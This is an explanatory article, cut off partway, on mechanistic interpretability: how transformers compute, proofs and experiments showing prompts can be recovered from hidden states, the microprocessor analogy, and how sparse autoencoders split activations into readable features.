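# Mechanistic interpretability: reconstructing internal states versus explaining model behaviour

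## What is a model's internal state, and how does recovering it differ from explaining behaviour?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that studies the numbers inside a neural network to learn how the network produces its outputs. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Some of its numbers, the weights, stay fixed once training ends, while the network computes others, the activations, anew for each input. Engineers choose the form of the arithmetic, but an automatic training procedure sets the weights, so nobody wrote down the method the trained network uses to answer a question. Anyone who has the weights can run the network and print every number it computes, but the numbers come without labels.

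*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) defines mechanistic interpretability by its search for the features, circuits and learned algorithms that give rise to a trained network's behaviour, and adds that researchers in the field do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". In practice, they pursue two goals that are easy to confuse. One is to recover all or part of what a network represents at some stage of its computation, and the other is to explain why the network behaves as it does. A method can recover these representations very well without helping to explain the behaviour.

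### Where the field came from

The term "mechanistic interpretability" first arose in work on image models, according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025). At the time, researchers usually interpreted an image classifier by highlighting the pixels that mattered most to its answer. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues proposed studying single neurons and the weights between them instead. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, they found neurons that respond to curves at particular angles, and a neuron that detects cars by combining car windows at the top of its input area with wheels at the bottom. They also set the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their account of how it worked, and the handmade version behaved much like the original.

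Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, extended the programme to the networks behind modern language models. They said they aimed to reverse engineer these networks, and compared this to a programmer working back from a compiled program to readable source code. They began with networks of at most two layers, with some standard parts removed, when the large language model GPT-3 already had 96 layers.

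*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) traces the idea to work in the 1990s that extracted simple state machines from recurrent networks. *Mechanistic?* (2024) points out that language researchers were already using several of the field's current methods before newcomers arrived from computer vision. Some of the language researchers complained that the newcomers were rediscovering their work. Two teams have since moved away from the original aim. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team announced that it was turning from ambitious reverse engineering towards solving particular safety problems directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar shift at the AI company Anthropic, whose team had long worked towards a full understanding of neural network mechanisms.

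### How a transformer computes the next word

A language model takes in text and gives a score to every possible next token, which can be a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The prompt has ten tokens, counting one for each word and one for the colon, and the model continues it with "Austin".

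Like most language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer. A transformer begins by looking up a list of numbers, a vector, for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes a result from them and adds it back. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. It carries the results of earlier layers to later ones but does no processing itself.

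Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that work side by side, and each head gives the position it is serving a set of weights over that position and all earlier ones. If x_j is the vector at position j and A_ij the weight that position i gives it, the head adds to position i the vector

W_O (Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j)

where W_V and W_O are matrices fixed by training. The matrix W_V selects what to take from each source position, the weights A_ij set how much comes from where, and W_O determines the form in which it arrives. Information about "Dallas" can reach the position of "is" by this route, and it has to reach it somehow, because the model computes its next-token scores from the final vector at the last position alone.

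The other part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. It is a bank of neurons, typically four times as many as there are numbers in the stream's vector. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes it through a simple nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector back to the stream in proportion to the result. Leaving out a rescaling step, one layer's update is

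h(l+1) = h(l) + attention(l) + MLP(l)

where h(l) is the stream on entry to layer l, and the MLP reads the stream after attention has added its share. Since every layer only adds, the stream at any depth equals the original token vectors plus everything that earlier layers wrote. Whatever one layer writes stays there unless a later layer writes its negative.

### The internal state as a table

The internal state at layer l is the whole residual stream at that depth. It is a table with T rows, one for each token position, and d columns, where d is the length of the vector at each position. Elhage and colleagues put d in the hundreds for small models and in the tens of thousands for large ones. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, has d = 4,096, so the Dallas prompt, which is 51 characters or ten tokens long, becomes 40,960 numbers at each layer. A 2,000-token document becomes about 8.2 million.

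Row t depends only on the tokens up to position t (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026, *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*), so the row for "capital" is the same whether the sentence goes on to mention Dallas or Oakland. The later layers take the complete table as their input, so anyone who has the table and the weights can run the rest of the network from that point. The row for "is" is not enough on its own, because attention in the later layers also uses the rows before it.

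The columns are harder to interpret than the rows. If the residual stream has meaningful parts, there is no reason to expect them to line up with its columns. If we rotated the whole vector space, and rotated the matrices that read from it and write to it to match, every column would hold entirely different numbers but the model would behave exactly the same.

### Features, superposition and circuits

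In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) divide reverse engineering into decomposing a network into parts, describing what the parts do, and validating the descriptions. The usual candidate for a part is a feature, meaning a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents. For example, "this text is in French" and "the next word should be a capital city" could both be features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found it hard to define "feature" to their satisfaction. They offered three working definitions and warned against settling on one too early.

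Most work assumes that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, an assumption known as the linear representation hypothesis. On this view an activation is a weighted sum

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

in which each W is the direction of one feature and each x is the strength with which that feature is present. The classic illustration comes from word vectors, where subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". The hypothesis does not require features to be simple functions of the text. Only the last step, from features to activation, has to be a plain sum.

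Superposition is the hypothesis that neural networks store more features than they have dimensions by representing them as directions that are almost at right angles to each other. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at exact right angles, but it can hold vastly more that are almost at right angles, with some interference between them. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this by training a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept only the two most important ones. When each feature was usually absent, so that two seldom appeared together, the network began to store the others too, at overlapping angles. This shows that superposition can happen in a network designed to encourage it, but researchers still dispute how well it describes large language models.

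Superposition would explain why many neurons in the image models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues also found that one layer of the network has a neuron that specifically detects cars, and that the next layer spreads the car signal over neurons that mostly detect dogs.

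Polysemantic neurons cause the most trouble when researchers trace circuits. A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out a computation, such as curve detectors that feed a circle detector. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations, and the weight alone isn't enough to distinguish them. This is the main reason researchers built tools such as sparse autoencoders, which are meant to split activations into features with one meaning each.

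### Four achievements on one prompt

A claim to have "decoded" or "read" a model's internal state can mean four different things: reading the numbers that make up the state, recovering the input from those numbers, rebuilding the numbers from a readable description, or explaining why the model produced its output. The Dallas prompt shows that doing one of these does little to guarantee another.

With access to the weights, it is easy to read the numbers exactly by running the model on the prompt and saving the table at the chosen layer. Without the weights it is usually impossible, because companies restrict access. The result is 40,960 numbers, and no one can recognise Dallas, Texas or anything else by looking at them.

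Recovering the input means working back from the table to the text. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) does this one token at a time. The first row depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries candidate tokens until one reproduces that row, keeps that token, and moves to the next row. In GPT-2 Small, an early open model, it recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. This matters for privacy, because a company that stores activations is in effect storing its users' text. But it doesn't explain the model's answer. Applied to the Dallas prompt, the method would return only the prompt itself, which doesn't contain the word "Texas".

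Rebuilding the state from a readable description requires more. A researcher turns an activation into something a person can read, recomputes the activation from that description alone, and compares the result with the original. The description may be a short list of features or, in recent work, ordinary prose. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe the activation at a single token position in words and a second to turn the words back into an activation. For the position of "is" in the Dallas prompt, a good description might be "a factual sentence about to name a state capital; the state is Texas" (an invented example).

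The standard score for the match is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is the true activation, ĥ the reconstruction, h̄ the average activation over a large body of text, and ‖·‖² the sum of squared differences across all d numbers. Perfect reconstruction scores 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report scores between 0.6 and 0.8. A score of 0.7 means that the squared error is 30% of the error from always guessing the average. It does not mean that the text contains 70% of what the activation encodes. The descriptions can also include plainly false details.

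Suppose, though, that the description were accurate and "Texas" could be read out of the activation. Researchers would then call it decodable, but the model might still not have *used* Texas to get to Austin. It might have memorised the ending from very similar sentences in its training data, so that Texas was represented in the activation but played no part in producing the answer. The output and the description of the state could be the same in either case.

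Explaining why the model gave its output means deciding between such accounts. Lindsey and colleagues first traced the computation in a replacement model, a more readable imitation of parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and found both a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a more direct one. They then changed the original model's activations during a run. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features, which they had identified with a prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento", which a purely memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not have produced.

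Explaining a model's behaviour does not require recovering its internal state completely. The imitation that led to the Texas result does not match the original's activations exactly, but it correctly indicated what would happen when the experimenters changed them. The token-by-token search of Nikolaou and colleagues, by contrast, recovers every token correctly and would work just as well on a network whose workings nobody understood. The Dallas prompt is a favourable case, though. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they estimate that even those accounts captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

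## Can the complete state at an intermediate layer be recovered?

With access to a model's weights, it is easy to copy the complete state at a layer as the model processes a text, but working out what the numbers mean is hard. Even an uninterpreted copy determines what the later layers will compute, and in practice it is usually enough to recover the text.

### What a copy of one layer determines

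A copy of the table entering layer 16 of a 32-layer model is enough to run the rest of the network, because the remaining computation uses only that table and the weights. Layer 16 rescales each row and multiplies it by fixed matrices to get three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. Attention then compares each position's query with the keys of that position and the earlier ones to decide how much of each value to bring in.

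Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, call this the residual Markov property, meaning that earlier computation affects the output only through the current residual stream. They tested it in six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters by transplanting the residual stream between runs on different tasks. At every layer, the output probabilities exactly matched those of the run that supplied the residual stream.

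The row for "is" alone would give that position's query, but not the keys and values of the earlier positions, which attention also needs. The last row is enough on its own only after the final attention step.

A copy of the vectors at layer 16 is enough to compute the next token, "Austin", but not to directly compute the token after that. To generate that later token, the model looks up a new vector for "Austin" and sends it through every layer, starting at the bottom. At each layer, the model also uses the keys and values of the first ten tokens at that layer, which it normally keeps in memory in the KV cache. Each layer computes its keys and values from its own input, so the copy can be used to calculate them for layer 16 and above, but not directly for the layers below.

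The missing keys and values are easy to recompute from the text. Qasim and colleagues discarded the cache, recomputed everything from scratch and got the same 30 tokens in all six models when each model always chose its top-scoring token. So if the text can be recovered from the copy at layer 16, that copy contains all the information needed to continue, although the keys and values must first be recomputed.

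### The proof that different prompts give different states

There are reasons to expect that it would not reveal the text. Several of a transformer's operations are many-to-one: the rescaling step, for example, gives the same result for a vector and for twice that vector. Nikolaou and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, prove that for text this almost never matters. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Their theorem is that, for all pairs of different prompts s and s′,

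r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ) with probability one

where θ stands for the trained weights and r(s; θ) for the final vector at the last position. A single row at the top of the network therefore identifies the entire prompt, at least in principle. The complete table at any lower layer must identify it too. That table determines the final row, so two prompts with the same table would also have the same final row.

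The theorem assumes a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. It assumes that the initial weights are sampled from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, and that training takes a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. It also assumes that the network's components are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness in which each function equals a convergent power series near every point.

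The proof begins with two prompts and treats the gap between their final vectors as a function of the weights:

g(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. One example of weights that separate the two prompts rules out the first case. If the prompts differ in their last token, we can choose weights that pass that token's vector through. If they differ earlier, we can set one attention head so that the last position draws almost entirely on the first place where they differ. Randomly chosen weights land in a set with no volume with probability zero. Since there are only finitely many pairs of prompts, the probability that the weights fail to separate at least one pair is also zero. Training preserves this result because a step of gradient descent cannot flatten a region of weights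 that has volume into one that has none, apart from exceptions that themselves have no volume.

von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the argument to the last row at each layer separately, provided that some setting of the weights separates all prompts at that layer. The proviso matters at the very bottom of the network, where the last row contains only the last token. It is also possible to break injectivity by hand. If an engineer gives two tokens the same input vector, no later layer can tell them apart.

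*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that "invertible" has several meanings in this literature. The theorem establishes that transformers are invertible over actual prompts, though they are not invertible over arbitrary lists of numbers. A more practical definition requires that the inverse can be found and run with feasible resources, which the theorem alone doesn't guarantee.

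*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) shows that a small change to the proof extends injectivity from internal states to the model's output, so two different prompts almost surely lead to different next-token probabilities. In that sense, the output probabilities are as complete a record of the prompt as any layer inside the network, but they don't explain how the model arrived at them.

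### How SipIt recovers a prompt

SipIt, a search algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, works through the prompt one token at a time, trying candidates at each position until one reproduces the recorded row. It needs at most T × V trials for a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens.

Trying the vocabulary in random order works but is slow. SipIt computes how the mismatch would change if the candidate's input vector moved slightly, and uses this gradient to choose which token to try next. In GPT-2 Small, random order took an average of 3,890 seconds per prompt, about 140 times as long as the guided search. A tenth of the prompts were random strings of tokens, and SipIt recovered these too, so it does not rely on guessing plausible sentences. In Llama-3.1-8B, with the weights rounded to 4 bits, it recovered all 50 prompts of ten tokens each. It took about nine minutes per prompt and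 tried, on average, about 270 of the 128,255 tokens in the vocabulary (0.21%).

The method tolerates some noise and still finds the right token if the error in each recorded row is less than half the distance between the rows of the two closest candidates. However, it needs every row. The theorem implies that the last row alone identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues offer no efficient way to get the prompt from that row and leave the problem to future work.

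Słowikowski and Majewski reran the released SipIt code on 100 ten-token prompts from web text and again recovered all of them, at 0.65 seconds per token. They also built a variant that adjusts a continuous vector until it reproduces the recorded row, then looks for the nearest real tokens. This recovered 66.9% of prompts in full, and 97.5% when they doubled the number of search steps and checked up to five times as many candidates. Most of the errors involved common function words, whose input vectors lie close together, and the correct token was usually near the top of the candidate list. The failures therefore came mostly from the search, not from information missing from the state. The variant's mistakes can also be detected without the original text, because the later rows stop matching after one wrong token.

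### Collisions and finite precision

The theorem is about real numbers, but computers round them to a fixed number of bits. The theorem therefore doesn't cover training on actual hardware, as von Strauss notes, or common practices such as clipping large gradients. For the models people use, the evidence for injectivity comes from tests.

Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text, computer code and a mixed corpus, and compared the last rows of every pair, about five billion pairs in all. None of the six models they tested produced a collision, which they defined as two rows less than 0.000001 apart. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. They then took the ten prompts whose rows were closest to others and appended every possible token to each. In Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, this produced about 34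 billion pairs per prompt, or 343 billion in total, and again there were no collisions.

GPT-2's vocabulary allows around 10⁹⁴ different prompts of 20 tokens, so the tests cover only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. The tests show that collisions are not common among ordinary texts and their close variants.

Some long prompts must share the same last row. A row in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each, and picking one of 128,255 tokens takes about 17 bits. Beyond roughly 3,900 tokens, there are therefore more possible prompts than possible rows. The complete table doesn't have this limit because each new token adds a row.

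Coarser rounding makes collisions likelier, and von Strauss works out when it becomes dangerous. If rounding uses steps of size δ, each number moves by at most δ/2 and a row of d numbers by at most √d · δ/2. Two rows a distance m apart therefore cannot merge as long as

δ < m / √d

Von Strauss tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on up to 100,000 texts and found no collisions at 16 bits, or after rounding the saved activations to 8 bits. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs of prompts collided, mostly in the deeper layers, where the condition fails. The rounding method was crude, with one step size for a whole layer, so a better one might cause fewer collisions. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions when they rounded the *weights* to 4 bits, but that is a milder test because the slightly altered network still computes finely graded activations, whereas rounding the activations merges neighbouring states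 directly.

Rounding also makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* discusses this as one common explanation of why the same prompt can give different outputs even without random sampling. A recomputed row may therefore differ from the recorded one in its last digits, and SipIt accepts any candidate within a small tolerance.

Much larger disturbances do not reliably hide the prompt either. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, added random noise to the last row at a middle layer and had an attacker who knew the noise's distribution try to pick the right prompt from a large set. None of the 1,536 Gaussian noise settings left the row both moderately useful for prediction and moderately private. Enough noise does hide the prompt, but it also makes the model's predictions worse. A trained inverter recovered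 94% of GPT-2 prompts exactly from clean states and none from states with the strongest kind of protection.

### What earlier inversions revealed by failing

Researchers were inverting image networks long before SipIt, with less exact results. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, looked for an image x whose representation came close to a recorded one, T₀, by minimising

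ℓ(rep(x), T₀) + λG(x)

Here rep(x) is the layer's response to the image, ℓ measures the mismatch, G(x) penalises images that look unnatural, and λ sets the balance between ℓ and G(x). Many images can fit equally well. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Mahendran and Vedaldi sampled these images to see which differences the layer ignores. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) trained a second network to reconstruct the image and found that it could recover colours and rough outlines even from the classifier's final class probabilities.

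Work from 2020 compared images rebuilt from a classifier's layer with images rebuilt by an autoencoder, a network trained only to compress and restore its input. The images from the classifier contained less of the original picture but more of what mattered for classifying it. The lost detail therefore showed what the classifier had kept for its task.

Early methods for text were also approximate. In 2023 Morris and colleagues trained a model to recover text from an embedding, a single vector that summarises a passage. The model guessed a text and repeatedly corrected it until its embedding came close to the target. Others trained models to recover text from next-token probabilities. In 2025 Thomas and colleagues recovered prompts from hidden states one token at a time, using a language model to rank the candidates, but they had no proof that the match would be unique.

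SipIt's perfect score is a stronger result than any of these, but in one respect we learn less about the network from it. Because SipIt recovers every prompt word for word, its reconstructions don't show which words mattered. Bell's measurements suggest that the information that identifies a prompt is spread widely through the state. In ten models, Bell took the 128 directions in which a small change most affects the prediction and measured how much of the distance between neighbouring prompts lay along them. The share was close to what 128 random directions would give, which is √(128/d) for a state of dimension d, or about 18% for d = 4,096. The finding is tentative because, for the larger models, Bell estimated the directions from only 200 texts and they were not stable. But it fits the general point that information can be decodable from a state without the network using it.

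### A complete record of a microchip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested how much a complete record of a system's activity helps us understand it, using a system whose workings are already known. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64, a close variant of which ran the Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, and written a simulator that gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. This complete record amounts to about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording then analysed the chip as neuroscientists analyse brains, treating three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its "behaviours".

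In one experiment, Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time, by forcing each into the "on" position, and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each of three games. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and disabling any of another 186 stopped only one. Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to infer from this, as a neuroscientist might with cells in a brain, that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game happens to need during start-up and another doesn't.

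Their other analyses had similar trouble. Some transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although none of those they examined was directly involved in setting it. A method for finding the main patterns in the activity of all the transistors picked out the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real and important, but finding them does little to explain how the chip processes information. None of the analyses produced the explanation a student of electrical engineering would give, which is that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and routes numbers from small stores called registers through a unit that does arithmetic. Jonas and Kording write that the results "stayed well short of what we would call a satisfying understanding".

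Jonas and Kording concede much of the obvious objection that a brain is not a microprocessor. They acknowledge that neurons are noisy, varied and far more densely connected than transistors, and that evolution does not work like a small team of engineers. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* adds that the engineer's explanation depends on the chip being a hierarchy of modules, and nobody knows whether the brain is one. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* calls the experiments "rigged" because the experimenters already knew how the chip works. That is hardly a flaw, since they needed this knowledge to identify the methods' wrong answers.

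The games were also poor experiments, which is a more damaging problem. Each game uses much of the chip at once, and the simulator was too slow to run far beyond start-up. Jonas and Kording accept that they would have learned more from disabling transistors if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. The study therefore shows that a particular set of methods failed on badly chosen tasks despite perfect data, not that experiments on a fully recorded system are hopeless.

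*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) argues that neuroscientists and interpretability researchers face many of the same problems, since both study large systems that nobody designed to be transparent. Language models are easier to study than Jonas and Kording's chip in that a researcher can write prompts that differ in a single fact, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Dallas and Oakland. But training does not produce a list of a model's parts, which makes the model harder to study. Engineers can supply such a list for the 6502, and Jonas and Kording remark that if they had known that processors contain adders, they could have looked for one.

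## How can a state be divided into parts that people can read?

Researchers who want a list of a language model's parts have to make one, because training does not produce it. Since 2023 they have mostly trained a second model, a sparse autoencoder, to break activations into simpler pieces. In autumn 2026 several researchers argued that this second model is often unnecessary, because people can read the network's own neurons directly.

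### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes one row of the internal state, such as the 4,096 numbers at the position of "is" in Llama-3.1-8B, and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a long list called a dictionary. The dictionary usually has many more entries than the row has numbers, often tens of thousands. If the network has packed many features into a small space at overlapping angles, a longer dictionary has room for a separate entry for each feature.

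The first half of the SAE, the encoder, works out how strongly each entry is present. For an activation h, the strengths are

f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

where W_e is a matrix with one row per dictionary entry, b_e is a list of offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry gets a score for how well h matches its row of the matrix, and an entry whose score is not above zero drops out. The result is the sparse code. It might have 65,000 numbers, of which all but fifty or a hundred are zero once the SAE has finished training.

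The decoder multiplies each strength by the direction of its entry and adds up the results:

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + b_d

Apart from the constant b_d, this is the same weighted sum as in the linear representation hypothesis. Anyone who uses an SAE therefore assumes that hypothesis, and the SAE can only find features that are directions.

To train the SAE, researchers run the language model on a very large body of text, save the activations at one layer, and adjust the encoder and decoder to reduce

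loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, weighted by λ, penalizes the total strength of the entries in use. Without this penalty, the SAE could rebuild each activation from thousands of entries at once, too many for anyone to read. Researchers also keep every direction at length one, because training could otherwise shrink the penalty to almost nothing by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long.

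Researchers don't specify which features an SAE should find, so training produces a dictionary of unlabelled directions. To label a direction, researchers find the passages of text on which it is strongest and look for what the passages have in common. A direction that is strong on "Houston", "the Lone Star State" and "Governor of Texas", and on little else, would probably be labelled "Texas". When there are tens of thousands of directions, researchers usually give the passages to a language model and ask it to propose the labels. They can then check a label by asking a model that is given only the label to predict where the direction will be active in new text.

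A label obtained this way describes what makes an entry active, which may differ from what the entry does to the output. It is also based on the examples that activate the entry most strongly, and weaker ones can look quite different. Researchers get a separate kind of evidence by switching an entry on artificially. In 2023 Anthropic reported that doing this changed the behaviour of a small language model in predictable ways.

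### Two perfect reconstructions of the same activation

A low reconstruction error does not show that the SAE has found the right parts. Suppose that an activation has only two numbers and the dictionary has three directions, all of length one: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) is then

3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1)

but it is also

5 × (0.6, 0.8)

Both reconstructions are perfect, with an FVE of 1, so their losses differ only in the penalty. With λ = 1, the penalty is 3 + 4 = 7 for the first and 5 for the second, so training favours the single direction.

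Infinitely many mixtures of the three directions also reconstruct the state perfectly. If we use an amount t of the third direction, we need 3 − 0.6t of the first and 4 − 0.8t of the second, for a total of 7 − 0.4t. This total falls steadily as t rises from 0 to 5, so the penalty is lowest when we use the third direction alone.

Suppose (1, 0) stands for "French", (0, 1) for "legal text" and (0.6, 0.8) for "French legal text". A French contract can then be correctly described either by the first two directions together or by the third alone. If the network computed the language and the type of document separately, and its later layers also used them separately, the two-part description would better reflect how the network works. The SAE would still use the single-part description because it gives a lower loss. The loss depends only on the activation, not on how earlier layers produced it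 or what later layers do with it.

The choice also depends on the kind of penalty. The activation (3, 1) can be written as 3 of the first direction plus 1 of the second, for a total strength of 4, or as 2.25 of the first plus 1.25 of the third, for a total strength of 3.5. A penalty on total strength is therefore lower for the second version, while a penalty on the number of directions used is the same for both, because each uses two.

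Penalising total strength has another drawback, called shrinkage, which is that the SAE systematically underestimates how strongly a direction is present. With λ = 1, a perfect reconstruction of (3, 4) uses 5 of the third direction and has a loss of 5. Using only 4.5 gives (2.7, 3.6), which has a squared error of 0.25, so the loss falls to 4.75.

### TopK, JumpReLU and crosscoders

Several SAE variants deal with shrinkage by no longer penalising total strength. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest strengths for each activation and sets the rest to zero. Since k limits the number of entries directly, the loss doesn't need a penalty that would shrink the remaining strengths. The drawback is that every token gets the same number of entries, whether it is a comma or a word central to the argument.

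A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each entry. It sets strengths below the threshold to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. This removes the many faint activations that an ordinary ReLU lets through, and it allows some tokens to use more entries than others. The penalty depends on the number of active entries, which is awkward to train with because a slight change to a threshold usually leaves that number the same and so doesn't show which way to adjust the threshold. Researchers get around this with a smoothed approximation.

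Whatever one layer writes to the residual stream normally stays there, so separate SAEs at layers 10 and 11 will find many of the same features and list them under different entries. A crosscoder reduces this duplication by reading several layers at once, computing one sparse code for all of them, and rebuilding each layer from that code with a separate set of directions. A feature that persists through ten layers then needs only one entry. Researchers also train crosscoders on two versions of a model, such as one before and one after fine-tuning, to see which features the versions share. Transcoders, which are also related to SAEs, predict an MLP's output from its input, and researchers use them mainly to trace circuits.

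Training SAEs for every layer of a large model takes a lot of compute, so many researchers rely on public collections. One of the largest is Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025. It contains SAEs and related models for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

Even good SAEs leave a lot to read. If 50 entries are active at each position, one layer gives 500 active entries for the ten-token Dallas prompt and 100,000 for a 2,000-token document. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, call many entries "boring" because they respond to syntax or particular words when the researcher is looking for something like distress or awareness of being tested.

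Their remedy is to average the residual stream over all the tokens in one turn of a conversation and train an SAE on the averages, which gives one short list per turn. They tried this at the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. In one example, the model was asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain the digit 9, and it answered 95 instead of 88. An ordinary SAE's strongest entries were about digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE's strongest entry was about wrong answers to number puzzles, which is what someone checking the conversation would want to know.

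The averages lose detail, however. Given only a list of active features, a language model picked the right turn out of ten 95% of the time with the ordinary features and 74% with the averaged ones. Yet it preferred the averaged features as a complete description of a turn in 77% of comparisons. The better list depends on whether the researcher needs to know exactly what a text said or roughly what was going on in it.

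### Feature splitting

Researchers choose the number of entries in a dictionary before training, and the choice affects which features appear. Anthropic compared this number to a "knob" that sets the resolution. A larger dictionary captures subtler distinctions but is harder to understand. Where a small dictionary has one general feature, a larger one may have several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting.

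In the two-number example, a dictionary with only (1, 0) and (0, 1) describes the French contract as 3 of "French" and 4 of "legal text". With room for one more entry, training can lower the penalty from 7 to 5 by adding "French legal text". This changes the description without changing the network, so counting the entries in a dictionary doesn't show how many features the network has.

Splitting can also leave gaps in the general features. In the larger dictionary, "French" has a strength of zero on the French contract because the narrower entry already represents the fact that the text is in French. Anyone who used the "French" entry to detect French text would find novels and newspapers but miss the contracts. Researchers call this feature absorption. It is hard to notice from the texts that activate the "French" entry, since those are all in French.

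A more basic worry is that features may not be directions at all. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a steering vector, which is added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. At four different strengths, the vector steered the model towards four different tasks. If a vector's direction represented one feature and its length represented how much of that feature was present, a longer vector should have produced more of the same behaviour. Hewitt also trained pairs of vectors that each steered towards one task but, when added together, steered towards an unrelated task.

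Hewitt set out to find vectors with these effects, so the experiments show that language models *can* respond to directions in a very nonlinear way, but not how often they do. Hewitt also grants that steering by addition generally works well. But the results mean that a label may be accurate for a direction at one strength and wrong at another, and a low reconstruction error would not reveal this. There are also other reasons to doubt SAEs, since they leave out part of every activation they rebuild, and those trained on networks with random weights also produce entries that look readable.

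### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Neurons are a more obvious candidate for the parts of a network than the columns of its residual stream. We can't rotate them, as we can the stream, without changing the model's behaviour, because each neuron passes its own weighted sum through a nonlinear function. Neurons also divide an MLP's work exactly. If neuron i has activation a_i and fixed output vector w_i, the MLP adds

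a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

to the stream, with no reconstruction error and no second model to train.

Researchers moved away from neurons because so many looked polysemantic. In the small language model that Anthropic studied in 2023, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A rater scored the interpretability of that model's neurons on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. In the same year, a project at OpenAI counted about 1.7% of a model's neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. Superposition became the usual explanation for such results. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025), for example, reviews work that builds on recent evidence that networks store features in superposition.

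However, a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. The research note *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three other possible causes, one of which is that the features are at right angles to each other but don't line up with the neurons. For example, two neurons could represent one feature in the direction (0.6, 0.8) and another in the direction (−0.8, 0.6). Both neurons respond to both features, so both look polysemantic. But there is no superposition, because the space has as many dimensions as features and the features don't overlap.

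### Cammarata's case for reading neurons directly

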